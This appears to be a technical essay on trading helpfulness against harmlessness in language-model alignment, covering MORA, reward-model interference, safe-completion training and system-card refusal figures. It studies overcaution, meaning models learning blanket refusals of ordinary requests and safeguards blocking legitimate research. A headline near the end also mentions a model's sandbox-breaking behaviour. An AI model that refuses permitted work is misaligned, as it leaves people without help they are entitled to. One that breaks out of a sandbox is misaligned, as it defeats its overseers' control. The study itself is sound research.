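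A comparison at equal compute has to count failed training runs too. With a budget of 24 runs and six trade-offs to cover, weighted-sum training could try four configurations for each trade-off. A rewarded soup could try twelve, because it needs only two experts, which can be merged in different proportions to cover all six trade-offs. If the developer wants just one trade-off, weighted-sum training could try 24 configurations, while the soup could still try only twelve. A fair report would therefore give results for both cases and choose the configurations using prompts that are not in the final test.

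Repeated runs would show which differences are real. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a two-point lead could easily be chance. With five seeds per method, the standard error falls to about 0.6. The scores should come from judges not used in training, and people should check a sample. *Which Preferences to Train On?* meets several of these conditions. It reports whole frontiers and uses five seeds and a second set of reward models, but it trained only a 7B model from 2023.

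## The objection that the frontier stays fixed

Data selection, merging and balancing all start from fixed inputs, chiefly the prompts, the reward models and the initial model. Huang and colleagues argued in May 2026 that these inputs already limit the rewards a response can earn. If so, every method covered so far only picks a point on a frontier that existed before training began. Huang and colleagues also apply this criticism to methods that steer a model's internal activations as it answers.

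Huang and colleagues argue that the conflict between objectives comes from prompts that serve only one of them. No reply to a request for a robbery plan can be both safe and useful to the robber. A full answer to a question about tax forms is both, but it teaches the model nothing about dangerous requests. A training set that pools these two kinds of prompt therefore has no examples of replies that had to be careful and useful at once. The model most easily learns a short, generic refusal from the dangerous prompts, and it may then refuse other prompts the same way. Changing the weights, merging two models or editing the gradients doesn't supply the missing examples, so their method, MORA, rewrites the prompts.

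Lin and colleagues had raised a similar objection in 2025. They called merging "compromise-based" and argued that training on several rewards at once leaves the objectives competing for the same parameters. They proposed OrthAlign as a solution, but Huang and colleagues now count it among the methods that only compromise. Both groups agree that earlier methods cannot escape a trade-off, but they disagree about its cause.

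### The frontier for a single prompt

The exact solution of the RLHF objective, given in the first section for one reward, also covers several. The reward becomes the weighted sum w·r(x, y), and the optimal policy is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(w·r(x, y)/β)

Suppose someone asks for the lethal dose of a painkiller, and the model has only three possible replies. Each has a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and another for harmlessness:

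- A refusal scores (0, 1).
- A full answer, with the exact figure, scores (1, 0).
- A safe partial answer scores (0.7, 0.7). It explains how an overdose harms the body and when to call for help, but leaves out the figure.

Real models do write replies of the third kind. Chen and colleagues report one that offers a romantic scene instead of an explicit one. They warn that this offer may still carry a risk of harmful content, so a harmlessness score below 1 seems fair.

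The table shows what training would do to two reference models. Model A rarely gives the partial answer, while model B gives it 30% of the time.

| Policy | Refusal | Full answer | Partial answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, untrained | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0.485 | 0.535 | 0 |
| A, equal weights, β = 0.5 | 0.488 | 0.439 | 0.073 | 0.490 | 0.539 | 0.005 |
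| A, helpfulness weight 0.8, β = 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.701 | 0.064 | 0.746 | 0.279 | 0.149 |
| A, equal weights, β = 0.1 | 0.379 | 0.341 | 0.280 | 0.537 | 0.575 | 0.283 |
| Model B, untrained | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.510 | 0.610 | 0 |
| B, equal weights, β = 0.5 | 0.349 | 0.261 | 0.390 | 0.534 | 0.622 | 0.018 |

The two scores add up to 1 for a refusal or a full answer, and to 1.4 for the partial answer. The average scores therefore add up to 1 plus 0.4 times the probability of the partial answer. Raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.5 to 0.8 changes both of model A's average scores a great deal, but their sum stays at about 1.03 because the partial answer remains rare.

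The objection is correct for a prompt with no partial answer, because the sum is then 1 under every policy and a developer can only choose how often the model refuses.

Starting from model B gives better scores on both objectives than starting from A with the same weights and β. Much of that advantage existed before training, when B scored 0.510 and 0.610. Lowering β to 0.1 also improves both of A's scores but moves the policy much further from the reference model.

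A result from Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, explains why model A has so little room to improve on both. They consider one small update of size η toward a higher weighted score s. To a first approximation, the average reward on objective m changes by

η · Cov(r_m, s)

where the program computes the covariance over the policy's own replies to each prompt and averages it over prompts. An objective improves if the replies with a high weighted score also tend to do well on that objective. With two objectives and a weighted sum, the covariance for helpfulness is its weight times its own variance, plus the other weight times its covariance with harmlessness. The second term is usually negative when the objectives conflict.

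For model A, both covariances are positive only if the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.495 and 0.503. At any other weight, a small update raises one score and lowers the other. For model B, the range is about 0.468 to 0.516, which is still narrow. The covariances can also change sign as the policy moves, so an objective that improves early in training may get worse later.

### What fixes the frontier

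In the example, four things determine the attainable frontier:

- *The reference model.* It determines which replies are within easy reach. If model A gave the partial answer once in a million replies, β would have to fall to about 0.015 before the trained policy gave it as often as a refusal.
- *The KL budget.* With equal weights, the policy gives the partial answer more and more often as β falls, and both scores approach 0.7.
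- *The prompts.* A request for a robbery plan may have no good partial answer at all.
- *The reward models.* They decide which replies count as good on both objectives.

The last of these matters for Huang and colleagues' evidence. They told the language model that scored helpfulness not to deduct points for illegal or dangerous content, and to give the lowest score to a reply with no useful information. Under that rule, a flat refusal gets the lowest score by definition. A reply that talked the robber out of his plan, like Anthropic's hostage negotiator, would score hardly any higher. A judge that gave credit for such a reply would produce a different frontier from the same prompts.

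If all four are held fixed, no method can pass the attainable frontier, because it is defined as the best that any policy can do. As the section on weighting showed, the frontier of average rewards can't bend inward when policies are unrestricted, so with perfect training, weighted-sum training could reach any point on it through a suitable choice of w and β. Merging or gradient editing could then only save compute.

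The objection is true when stated this precisely, but it has little bearing on real methods. The frontier measured from trained models may lie well inside the attainable one, in which case a better method can still raise both scores. Some methods also change what the argument holds fixed. MOPO replaces its reference model during training, MVA's free coefficients let the merged model move further from the base model, and rewriting responses adds replies that the original data lacked.

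Rame and colleagues made much the same qualification in 2023, noting that the true frontier is unknown in real applications and has to be defined relative to a training procedure. A better starting model, algorithm, dataset or choice of settings could therefore improve on it. Huang and colleagues differ in claiming that the prompts are the most important limit.

### Drawing more samples from the same model

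To test that claim, Huang and colleagues had their starting model write 16, 32 or 64 replies to each prompt, using prompts from SafeRLHF for safety and HelpSteer2 for helpfulness. In each training pair, the preferred reply was the safe one with the highest reward-model score. The rejected reply was the lowest-scoring unsafe one or, if every reply was safe, the lowest-scoring safe one. They then trained with DPO, either on the two objectives in turn or on both at once.

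| Training | Samples per prompt | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 46.73% | 50.00% |
| In turn | 16 | 99.81% | 39.56% |
| In turn | 32 | 97.88% | 34.40% |
| In turn | 64 | 97.50% | 46.39% |
| Both at once | 16 | 99.52% | 54.41% |
| Both at once | 32 | 99.61% | 53.04% |
| Both at once | 64 | 99.42% | 54.33% |

When the model trained on both objectives at once, four times as many samples made no difference to helpfulness. Training on helpfulness alone had reached 68.32%, so there was room for improvement. This is the paper's best evidence that a developer can't overcome the trade-off just by sampling more.

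The runs that trained on the objectives in turn are harder to interpret. Helpfulness showed no clear trend, and was lowest with 32 samples and 12 points higher, its highest, with 64. This suggests that chance or some detail of the training order had a large effect.

Huang and colleagues also report that on helpfulness prompts, the share of replies with the top two scores changed by less than 2% as the number of samples grew. If the percentages cover all the replies, as the wording suggests, we would expect this from an unchanged model. Drawing 64 replies instead of 16 gives a more precise estimate of how often the model writes a good one and should improve the best reply to each prompt, but it doesn't make good replies more common.

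Even 64 samples will usually miss a rare reply. A reply with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in 16 samples and a 6% chance in 64. Once such a reply has been found, training that keeps drawing new replies from the updated policy can make it common. Suppose a refusal has a probability of about one half, the partial answer starts at 1 in 1,000, and each round of training uses β = 0.1 relative to the policy from the round before. With equal weights, each round multiplies the odds of the partial answer against a refusal by about 7.4. After three rounds, the partial answer is about four-fifths as common as a refusal. The three rounds are equivalent to a single round with β = 0.033, so the policy also moves further from where it started.

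A more basic difficulty is that samples from one model show only what it tends to write, so they can't show whether the prompt or the model's habits set the limit. To tell the two apart, someone would have to write the best possible reply to each safety prompt, by hand or with a stronger model, and score it on both objectives. If those replies were also safe but useless, the limit would come from the prompts.

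The test scores don't isolate the limit either, because each test prompt measured only one objective. If training on robbery requests makes answers about cooking worse, the model has probably learned to refuse too broadly, and a method that prevents this could raise helpfulness without changing any prompts.

### Tuned weights against special optimizers

Stronger support for the objection comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks. Researchers in that field developed optimizers such as MGDA and PCGrad to reduce conflict between tasks. In theory, such an optimizer can't beat minimizing a weighted sum of the losses if every loss is convex, or roughly shaped like a single bowl. Every point on the frontier then minimizes some weighted sum, so well-chosen weights and enough training will reach it. The losses of neural networks aren't convex, so these optimizers could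 still help.

In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tested whether multi-task optimizers improve on fixed task weights. They trained models to translate English into both French and Chinese, and traced a frontier with fixed weights by varying the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. Models trained with MGDA, PCGrad and three other optimizers all fell on that same frontier. In most runs, the optimizers barely changed the task weights during training.

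When Romanian replaced Chinese, the special optimizers did worse. The Romanian dataset was small, and one choice of fixed weights gave the best test results on both languages. The optimizers settled on nearly equal weights, which generalized less well.

Xin and colleagues suspect that badly tuned baselines explain many reported gains. They simulated researchers who each try only three learning rates and keep the best result. That result varied six to seven times as much with the choice of learning rates as with the random seed. A new method can therefore appear better over several seeds just because its learning rates happened to suit it.

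They also found that a deeper network improved the frontier for both languages. It was four times as deep as the original and trained with a plain weighted sum, yet it ran slightly faster than the original with MGDA, because computing a separate gradient for each task slowed training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. This supports the complaint about optimizers but not the idea that prompts are the main limit, since the training data stayed the same.

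Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, used an even simpler baseline. They added up the losses with equal weights instead of tuned ones and used standard ways of preventing overfitting, such as early stopping. No special optimizer consistently beat this baseline on their image and reinforcement-learning tasks. They suggest that the optimizers helped in earlier studies because these methods also reduce overfitting.

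According to *AutoScale* (2025), large experiments keep finding that weighted sums of the objectives match or beat specialized optimizers, even though in theory weighted sums miss the parts of a frontier that bend inward. An optimizer that finds a good compromise directly could still save the work of searching for weights, even if it never moves the frontier.

### The same test with language models

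Most of these studies used supervised tasks, where every example has a correct answer. Lu and Jiang compared nine existing methods in reinforcement learning, training small Qwen language models to solve mathematics problems accurately, briefly and clearly. Five of the methods, including the plain weighted sum, combine rewards, and the other four, including MGDA, combine gradients.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, eight of the nine methods made answers shorter and clearer but less accurate as training went on. The ninth, PAMA, failed to learn. With the weighted sum, accuracy peaked at about 0.50 and ended at 0.36. Training on accuracy alone ended at 0.535, only slightly below its peak, so most of the loss came from combining the objectives rather than from unstable training.

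Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, also seems to reach a different compromise on this model. It raises an objective's weight whenever the covariance between that objective and the training signal falls below a target. With the highest target they tested, the weight on accuracy reached 74% of the total. Accuracy rose from 0.358 to 0.435, but the conciseness score fell from 0.959 to 0.859. In another comparison, two of the older methods ended slightly more accurate than COVER, but their answers were three to four times as long. A developer might have reached similar trade-offs by picking different fixed weights.

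Qwen3-1.7B-Base behaved differently under the same training procedure. PAMA failed again, and the weighted sum's accuracy fell 0.20 from its peak as its answers shrank to about 210 tokens. The other seven methods and COVER improved all three objectives.

So the choice of method does matter for some models. This doesn't contradict Xin and colleagues, because their finding was about weights chosen from a whole range, and this comparison includes only one weighted-sum run for this model. A weighted sum with less emphasis on short answers might also have kept the model's accuracy.

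### Methods that stop short

Huang and colleagues' own results show that some methods do fall short of the attainable frontier. In one comparison, every method worked with SafeRLHF for safety and UltraFeedback for helpfulness. These are the results for four of them, none of which used rewritten prompts:

| Method | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 56.15% | 71.05% |
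| Rewarded soup | 60.38% | 67.32% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.00% | 69.06% |
| RS-DPO with weighted rewards | 94.03% | 70.06% |

MO-ODPO and RS-DPO both beat the rewarded soup on helpfulness and harmlessness, by more than 30 points on harmlessness. The soup was therefore not on the frontier, unless the other two methods had a larger KL budget. RS-DPO scored one point lower than ordinary DPO on helpfulness but 38 points higher on harmlessness.

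Both methods also have a helpful win rate of about 70%, far above the 53–54% where Huang and colleagues' sampling experiment levelled off. Both experiments used safety prompts from the same dataset, so those prompts can't have set a ceiling at 54%. The change from HelpSteer2 to UltraFeedback probably explains much of the difference.

Lu and Jiang offer one reason why training might stop too early. Let V be the average weighted score that a policy earns on a prompt and V* the best possible one. They look for conditions under which

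½‖∇V‖² ≥ μ · (V* − V)

for some positive number μ. This is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. If it holds, the gradient can only vanish when V has reached V*, so training can't get stuck at a worse policy.

Their formula for μ includes the ratio p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy assigns to the best reply. With equal weights, the best reply in the painkiller example is the partial answer. The ratio is 0.05 for model A and 0.43 for model B, so model B is more likely to meet the condition. If p is too small, μ is negative and the guarantee no longer holds.

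That doesn't prove that training will get stuck, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The proof also assumes that the gradients from different tokens reinforce each other, which depends on the model. Still, the condition suggests how the same method could improve every objective on one model and sacrifice accuracy on another. It also fits the worked example, where a model that already gives some good partial answers is a better place to start.

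### Conflict inside the reward model

Some of the trade-off may come from the reward models' scores. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 reward models on Anthropic's data for helpfulness, for harmlessness, or for both, using six small models from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families and three random seeds. The reward models trained on both objectives often did worse than those trained on one. On one set of dangerous requests that a model should refuse, those trained only on harmlessness picked the right reply 96% of the time, compared with 42% for those trained on both.

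To measure the loss, Tanwar and Atanasova took the cases that at least one specialist got right and counted how many the mixed model also got right. The average was 57% on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. These figures are hard to judge because the specialists often follow opposite rules. If one always prefers the refusal and the other never does, one of them will be right on every two-way choice, so a mixed model that guessed at random would score 50%. The mixed models retained simple distinctions best. They kept 87% of the correct answers on refusing offensive requests, but only about 24% on several tests in which an answer looks helpful without following the instructions.

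Tanwar and Atanasova then identified the neurons with the highest average activation on each objective's data. About half of the neurons in the two specialists' combined sets were shared, compared with 30% for random sets spread over the layers in the same way. Switching off the shared neurons in the mixed model lowered its accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

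They also copied the shared neurons' activations from each specialist into the mixed model. On harmlessness tasks, the two specialists' activations usually pushed accuracy in opposite directions. The agreement score was −0.5, on a scale from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always the same), compared with 0.375 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks, the score was only −0.04. The evidence that the objectives compete for the same neurons is therefore much clearer for harmlessness.

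A faulty reward model can lead any training method away from a good reply. Suppose a mixed reward model gives the partial answer a combined score of 0.45 instead of 0.7, and scores the refusal correctly at 0.5. With β = 0.1, training would then cut the odds of the partial answer against a refusal by about 40%, instead of multiplying them by 7.4. Rewards can also be too weak even when they rank the replies correctly. Tanwar and Atanasova found that the mixed models' scores were closer to zero than the specialists', even on cases that both got right. Halving every gap between rewards has the same effect as doubling β, which keeps the optimal policy closer to the reference model.

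Better reward models could therefore improve the trade-off without any change to the prompts, but many developers already avoid this problem. MODPO and weighted-sum RLHF, for example, can use a separate reward model for each objective, so the objectives don't have to share neurons during scoring. Anthropic's 2022 experiments suggest that the interference may also shrink as reward models get larger.

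## Attempts to move the frontier outward

If single-purpose prompts limit the scores, training on prompts that call for both care and usefulness should raise harmlessness and helpfulness together. Huang and colleagues tested this with Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation (MORA), which creates new prompts by joining a dangerous request to a harmless one.

### How MORA builds its training data

1. *Find prompts with low helpfulness.* The starting model answers safety prompts, and a language model grades the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Prompts whose answers average below 3.5 go on to the next step.
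2. *Fuse them with ordinary requests.* The program pairs each of these prompts with a random helpful request. A language model then writes four natural-sounding messages that contain both, in styles such as a casual "by the way" or an angry rant. The two requests have to stay independent, so that a reply can grant one and decline the other.
3. *Sample replies.* The starting model writes eight replies to each message. The classifier Llama-Guard-3-8B marks each reply as safe or unsafe, and a reward model scores it.
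4. *Keep the widest margin.* The program discards any message whose eight replies are all safe or all unsafe. From the rest, it keeps the one with the largest gap between the highest-scoring safe reply and the lowest-scoring unsafe reply.
5. *Form a pair.* The safe reply becomes the preferred response, the unsafe one becomes the rejected response, and the model trains on these pairs with DPO.

An invented fused prompt might read: "Where does freelance income go on the tax form? Oh, and how can I read my flatmate's texts without her noticing?" A good reply explains the form and declines to help with the texts. Suppose the four versions of this message produce these results:

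| Version | Safe replies | Best safe score | Worst unsafe score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 of 8 | 9 | None | Discarded |
| 2 | 5 of 8 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 of 8 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 of 8 | None | 4 | Discarded |

The program keeps version 3. The preferred reply is safer than the rejected one and has a higher reward score, so the two signals agree. The agreement filter from the section on data selection also produces this agreement, but it does so by dropping hard prompts, whereas MORA attaches an easy request to each of them.

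A reply that refuses both requests is safe, so it can never be the rejected response. As a result, none of the pairs ranks "explain the form, decline the rest" above a blanket refusal, even though MORA is meant to stop blanket refusals.

Combining the requests also doesn't resolve the original conflict. The best reply scores well because half of the message was harmless, but the question about the flatmate's texts still has no answer that is both safe and useful to the person asking.

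### What MORA achieved

In the main experiments, 5,856 fused prompts replaced the ordinary safety data. These are the results for Llama-3 when it trained on harmlessness and helpfulness at the same time:

| Method | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate | Average as printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.73 | 50.00 | 48.73 |
| MO-ODPO | 95.00 | 69.06 | 82.03 |
| RS-DPO with weighted rewards | 94.03 | 70.06 | 82.04 |
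| MORA | 96.54 | 79.13 | 86.67 |

MORA's two scores average 87.84, not 86.67 as the paper's table reports. The starting model's average should be 48.37, and the printed figure probably has two digits swapped. The table's other six averages are correct. The gains the paper reports for MORA on each score match the scores themselves, so the mistake is more likely in MORA's average. In that case, MORA leads the best baseline by about 5.8 points rather than the reported 4.63.

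MORA also did well when the models trained on harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness in turn. Across two models and two datasets, it had or tied for the best score in 11 of 12 cases. With Llama-3 and UltraFeedback, it beat OrthAlign by 12 points on harmlessness, 5 on helpfulness and 6 on truthfulness.

The trade-off remained, though. In an experiment with two objectives, training on helpfulness alone gave a win rate of 77.23%. With MORA, the win rate was 73.23% when harmlessness training came first and 64.38% when it came second. The harmless rate was above 99% in both cases.

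### The missing control

Huang and colleagues did not train a model on an equal number of unfused prompts, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from fusion. Each fused prompt adds an ordinary request to the safety data, and that alone might stop the model from learning to refuse everything. A proper control would use the same questions about tax and the flatmate as two separate prompts, and would sample and select the replies the same way.

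The baseline closest to MORA is RS-DPO with weighted rewards, which builds its training pairs similarly but from unfused prompts. MORA scored 2.5 points higher on harmlessness and 9.1 points higher on helpfulness. Some of that difference may come from MORA's rule that the preferred reply must be safe and the rejected one unsafe.

In another experiment, the team kept 10,000 ordinary safety examples and added up to 5,000 fused ones. As the number of fused examples grew, the helpful win rate rose steadily to as much as 73%, while the harmless rate stayed above 97%. But the safety data also grew by up to half, and no run added 5,000 unfused examples for comparison.

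The test prompts, from AdvBench and AlpacaEval, weren't fused either, so the scores don't measure how well the model handles both kinds of request in one message. The paper gives one example of such a message, a request to balance a chemical equation that ends by asking how to make a bomb. The starting model balanced the equation and then began to discuss bombs. The MORA model declined the bomb question and explained the equation at much greater length. Its final formula was right, but it miscounted the oxygen atoms when checking it.

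MORA is a data method that changes the training examples and leaves DPO unchanged. If fusion explains its success, the frontier that earlier methods reached depended on their training prompts. But every method in the comparison started from the same model and was evaluated with the same test prompts and judges. MORA's scores must therefore have already been attainable, unless its training moved the policy further from the starting model than the other methods did. Its results are better evidence that the other methods fell short of the attainable frontier than that MORA moved it.

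### From refusals to safe answers

AI companies have also tried to improve both objectives by changing the replies and the rewards. An early example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022. As Song describes it, a model criticizes and revises replies according to written principles, and this process produces the preference labels. Revision can supply good answers to harmful requests, which Anthropic's earlier helpfulness and harmlessness data lacked. Anthropic claimed that the method made its assistant both less harmful and less evasive.

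Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI developed and used for its o1 and o3 models, teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy. The developer adds the policy to a prompt, records the model's reasoning and answer, and removes the examples with unsafe answers. The model then trains on the remaining examples without the policy in the prompt, so it has to learn to recall the rules. OpenAI claimed this reduced both harmful answers and needless refusals.

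But the model still had to choose between complying and refusing, and that choice could depend on the wording of the request. In an example from *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), o3 received two requests for the same details about igniting a firework material from a distance. It fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began "Tell me how to light".

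Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, introduced safe-completion training to replace this choice, and OpenAI used it for GPT-5. The model first learns three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each reply then gets a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

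r = h · s

A reply can earn a high h directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering something else that serves the user's interests. Here are invented scores for the painkiller question:

| Reply | h | s | Product | Weighted sum, 0.8 on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

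The weighted sum favours the exact figure, but the product gives it no reward, however useful it is. A flat refusal earns little, so training pushes the model towards a better safe answer.

Yuan and colleagues say the aim is to be as helpful as possible while strictly following the safety policy, but multiplying h by s can still favor a reply with a minor violation. A reply with h = 1 and s = 0.7 earns more than a fully safe reply with h = 0.6.

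Safe-completion training also changes what counts as a good reply, since a flat refusal and a refusal with useful alternatives can now get very different helpfulness scores. OpenAI also revised its policy on illegal activity. The old policy ruled out requests for advice or instructions on wrongdoing, while the new test is whether the reply would make the harmful act materially easier. Some general answers that used to break the rules are now acceptable, so part of the improvement comes from the change in policy.

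### Evidence for safe-completion training

Yuan and colleagues ran the kind of control that MORA lacks. They trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training, and kept the amount of safety training and all other parts of the training the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides their safety training.

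Human reviewers compared the models' replies to 2,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, chosen to test how the models handle illegal activity. Three to five people judged each comparison without seeing OpenAI's policy. The last column shows how often they found that model's reply more helpful than the other's, with ties excluded from both counts.

| Model | Rated safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
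| Safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made the model much more helpful without making it less safe. The same people judged both qualities on the same replies, so a model couldn't do well just by distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. This result is stronger evidence of progress than MORA's scores, but it doesn't trace a whole frontier because the comparison includes each method at only one setting.

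Automated graders also scored both models on about 9,000 prompts. On malicious prompts, safe-completion training raised helpfulness by more than one point on a four-point scale. Some of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a flat refusal 1, safety advice 2, and useful alternatives 3. Safety on these prompts was similar overall but slightly worse for illegal activity, where the authors think the extra failures were mostly minor. A reward that tolerates small violations could produce this pattern.

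GPT-5 Thinking's failures on dangerous biology questions were also less severe than o3's. Graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison on the same questions, the model trained with safe completions was as safe as the other model and scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) continues in this direction with a method that keeps the model's decision to refuse but steers the refusal toward explanations and constructive alternatives.

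### Where deployed models stand

A stronger starting model may improve both objectives because it can recognize more kinds of requests and write better partial answers. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments, larger reward models handled two objectives with less loss. Yuan and colleagues think safe-completion training suits stronger models especially well.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, handling harmful requests more safely while being less likely to refuse harmless ones or add needless warnings. OpenAI ran the tests on difficult conversations and without its additional safeguards, so the results don't measure how often Astra makes mistakes in ordinary use. The comparison is also between whole models, so it doesn't separate the effects of better safety training from those of greater general ability.

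Anthropic's models don't always improve on both measures. *Section 8*, an online digest of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these figures:

| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.27% | 0.71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 97.84% | 0.06% |

Opus 4.6 gives fewer harmful replies than Mythos Preview but refuses more harmless requests. Given 10,000 harmful requests and 10,000 harmless ones, Opus 4.6 would give about 73 harmful replies and 71 needless refusals, while Mythos Preview would give about 216 and 6. Almost all the difference in harmful replies comes from questions about illegal drugs and other controlled substances, where Mythos Preview gave harmful replies more than a quarter of the time.

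That category was new, so the figures aren't comparable with those in earlier cards. For example, Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports a harmless rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1, but this doesn't mean it is safer than Mythos Preview.

The trade-off is clearer in cybersecurity, where the same skill can defend or attack a system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the company's usual extra safeguards. The model helped with harmless and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious ones least often. In Anthropic's tests of coding agents, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones.

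Greater ability can also make the trade-off harder, because a stronger model's answers can do more damage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the company chose a wider safety margin for Fable because of its increased cyber capabilities. As a result, Fable's classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous requests, still blocked some harmless uses.

Better classifiers can recover some of that loss. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing and said the safeguards were just as robust. If so, users gained access without extra risk. But Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, and many of these requests presumably come from legitimate researchers.

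### When the useful detail is the harm

For some requests, no better answer is possible because the useful detail is itself dangerous. When GPT-5 received the firework question, it declined to give the figures, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered a circuit template without numbers. That is a good reply, but a licensed professional who needed the figures would still lack them. The same problem arises with a question about the lethal dose of a painkiller, because any answer that includes the dose is a full answer.

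More training data can't change this, but developers can give different people different answers if they know more about who is asking. Anthropic does this by releasing one model in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable is available to everyone with strong safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for access to Mythos.

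Suppose 1,000 people want to know how to exploit a software flaw, and 990 of them want to protect their own systems. A model that answers everyone helps 990 defenders and 10 attackers, while one that refuses everyone helps nobody. If a verification program approves 600 defenders and one attacker, a model that answers only approved people can help those 600 defenders at a much lower risk, though it also helps the one attacker and refuses the other 390 defenders.

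### When people disagree about what is good

Better training can reduce some disagreements between people. In the example from the previous section, the safe partial answer scored 0.7 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The pharmacist, who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8, prefers the exact figure, which has a weighted score of 0.8, to the partial answer, which has 0.7. The parent, who gives helpfulness a weight of 0.2, prefers a refusal by the same margin. If training produced a partial answer that scored 0.85 on both objectives, both people would prefer it to their current choice.

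This only works if the pharmacist and the parent agree on the scores. The pharmacist might think withholding facts from adults is itself harmful, while the parent might think any discussion of overdoses is risky. They would give the same reply different scores for harmlessness, and no single reward model could match both. Collecting more labels would measure their disagreement more accurately but wouldn't resolve it.

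A developer then has to decide whose standard to use. OpenAI's policy, for example, allows a broad overview of car thieves' methods but not detailed instructions. A police instructor might want more detail, and a victim of car theft might want less, even if they agreed on all the facts.
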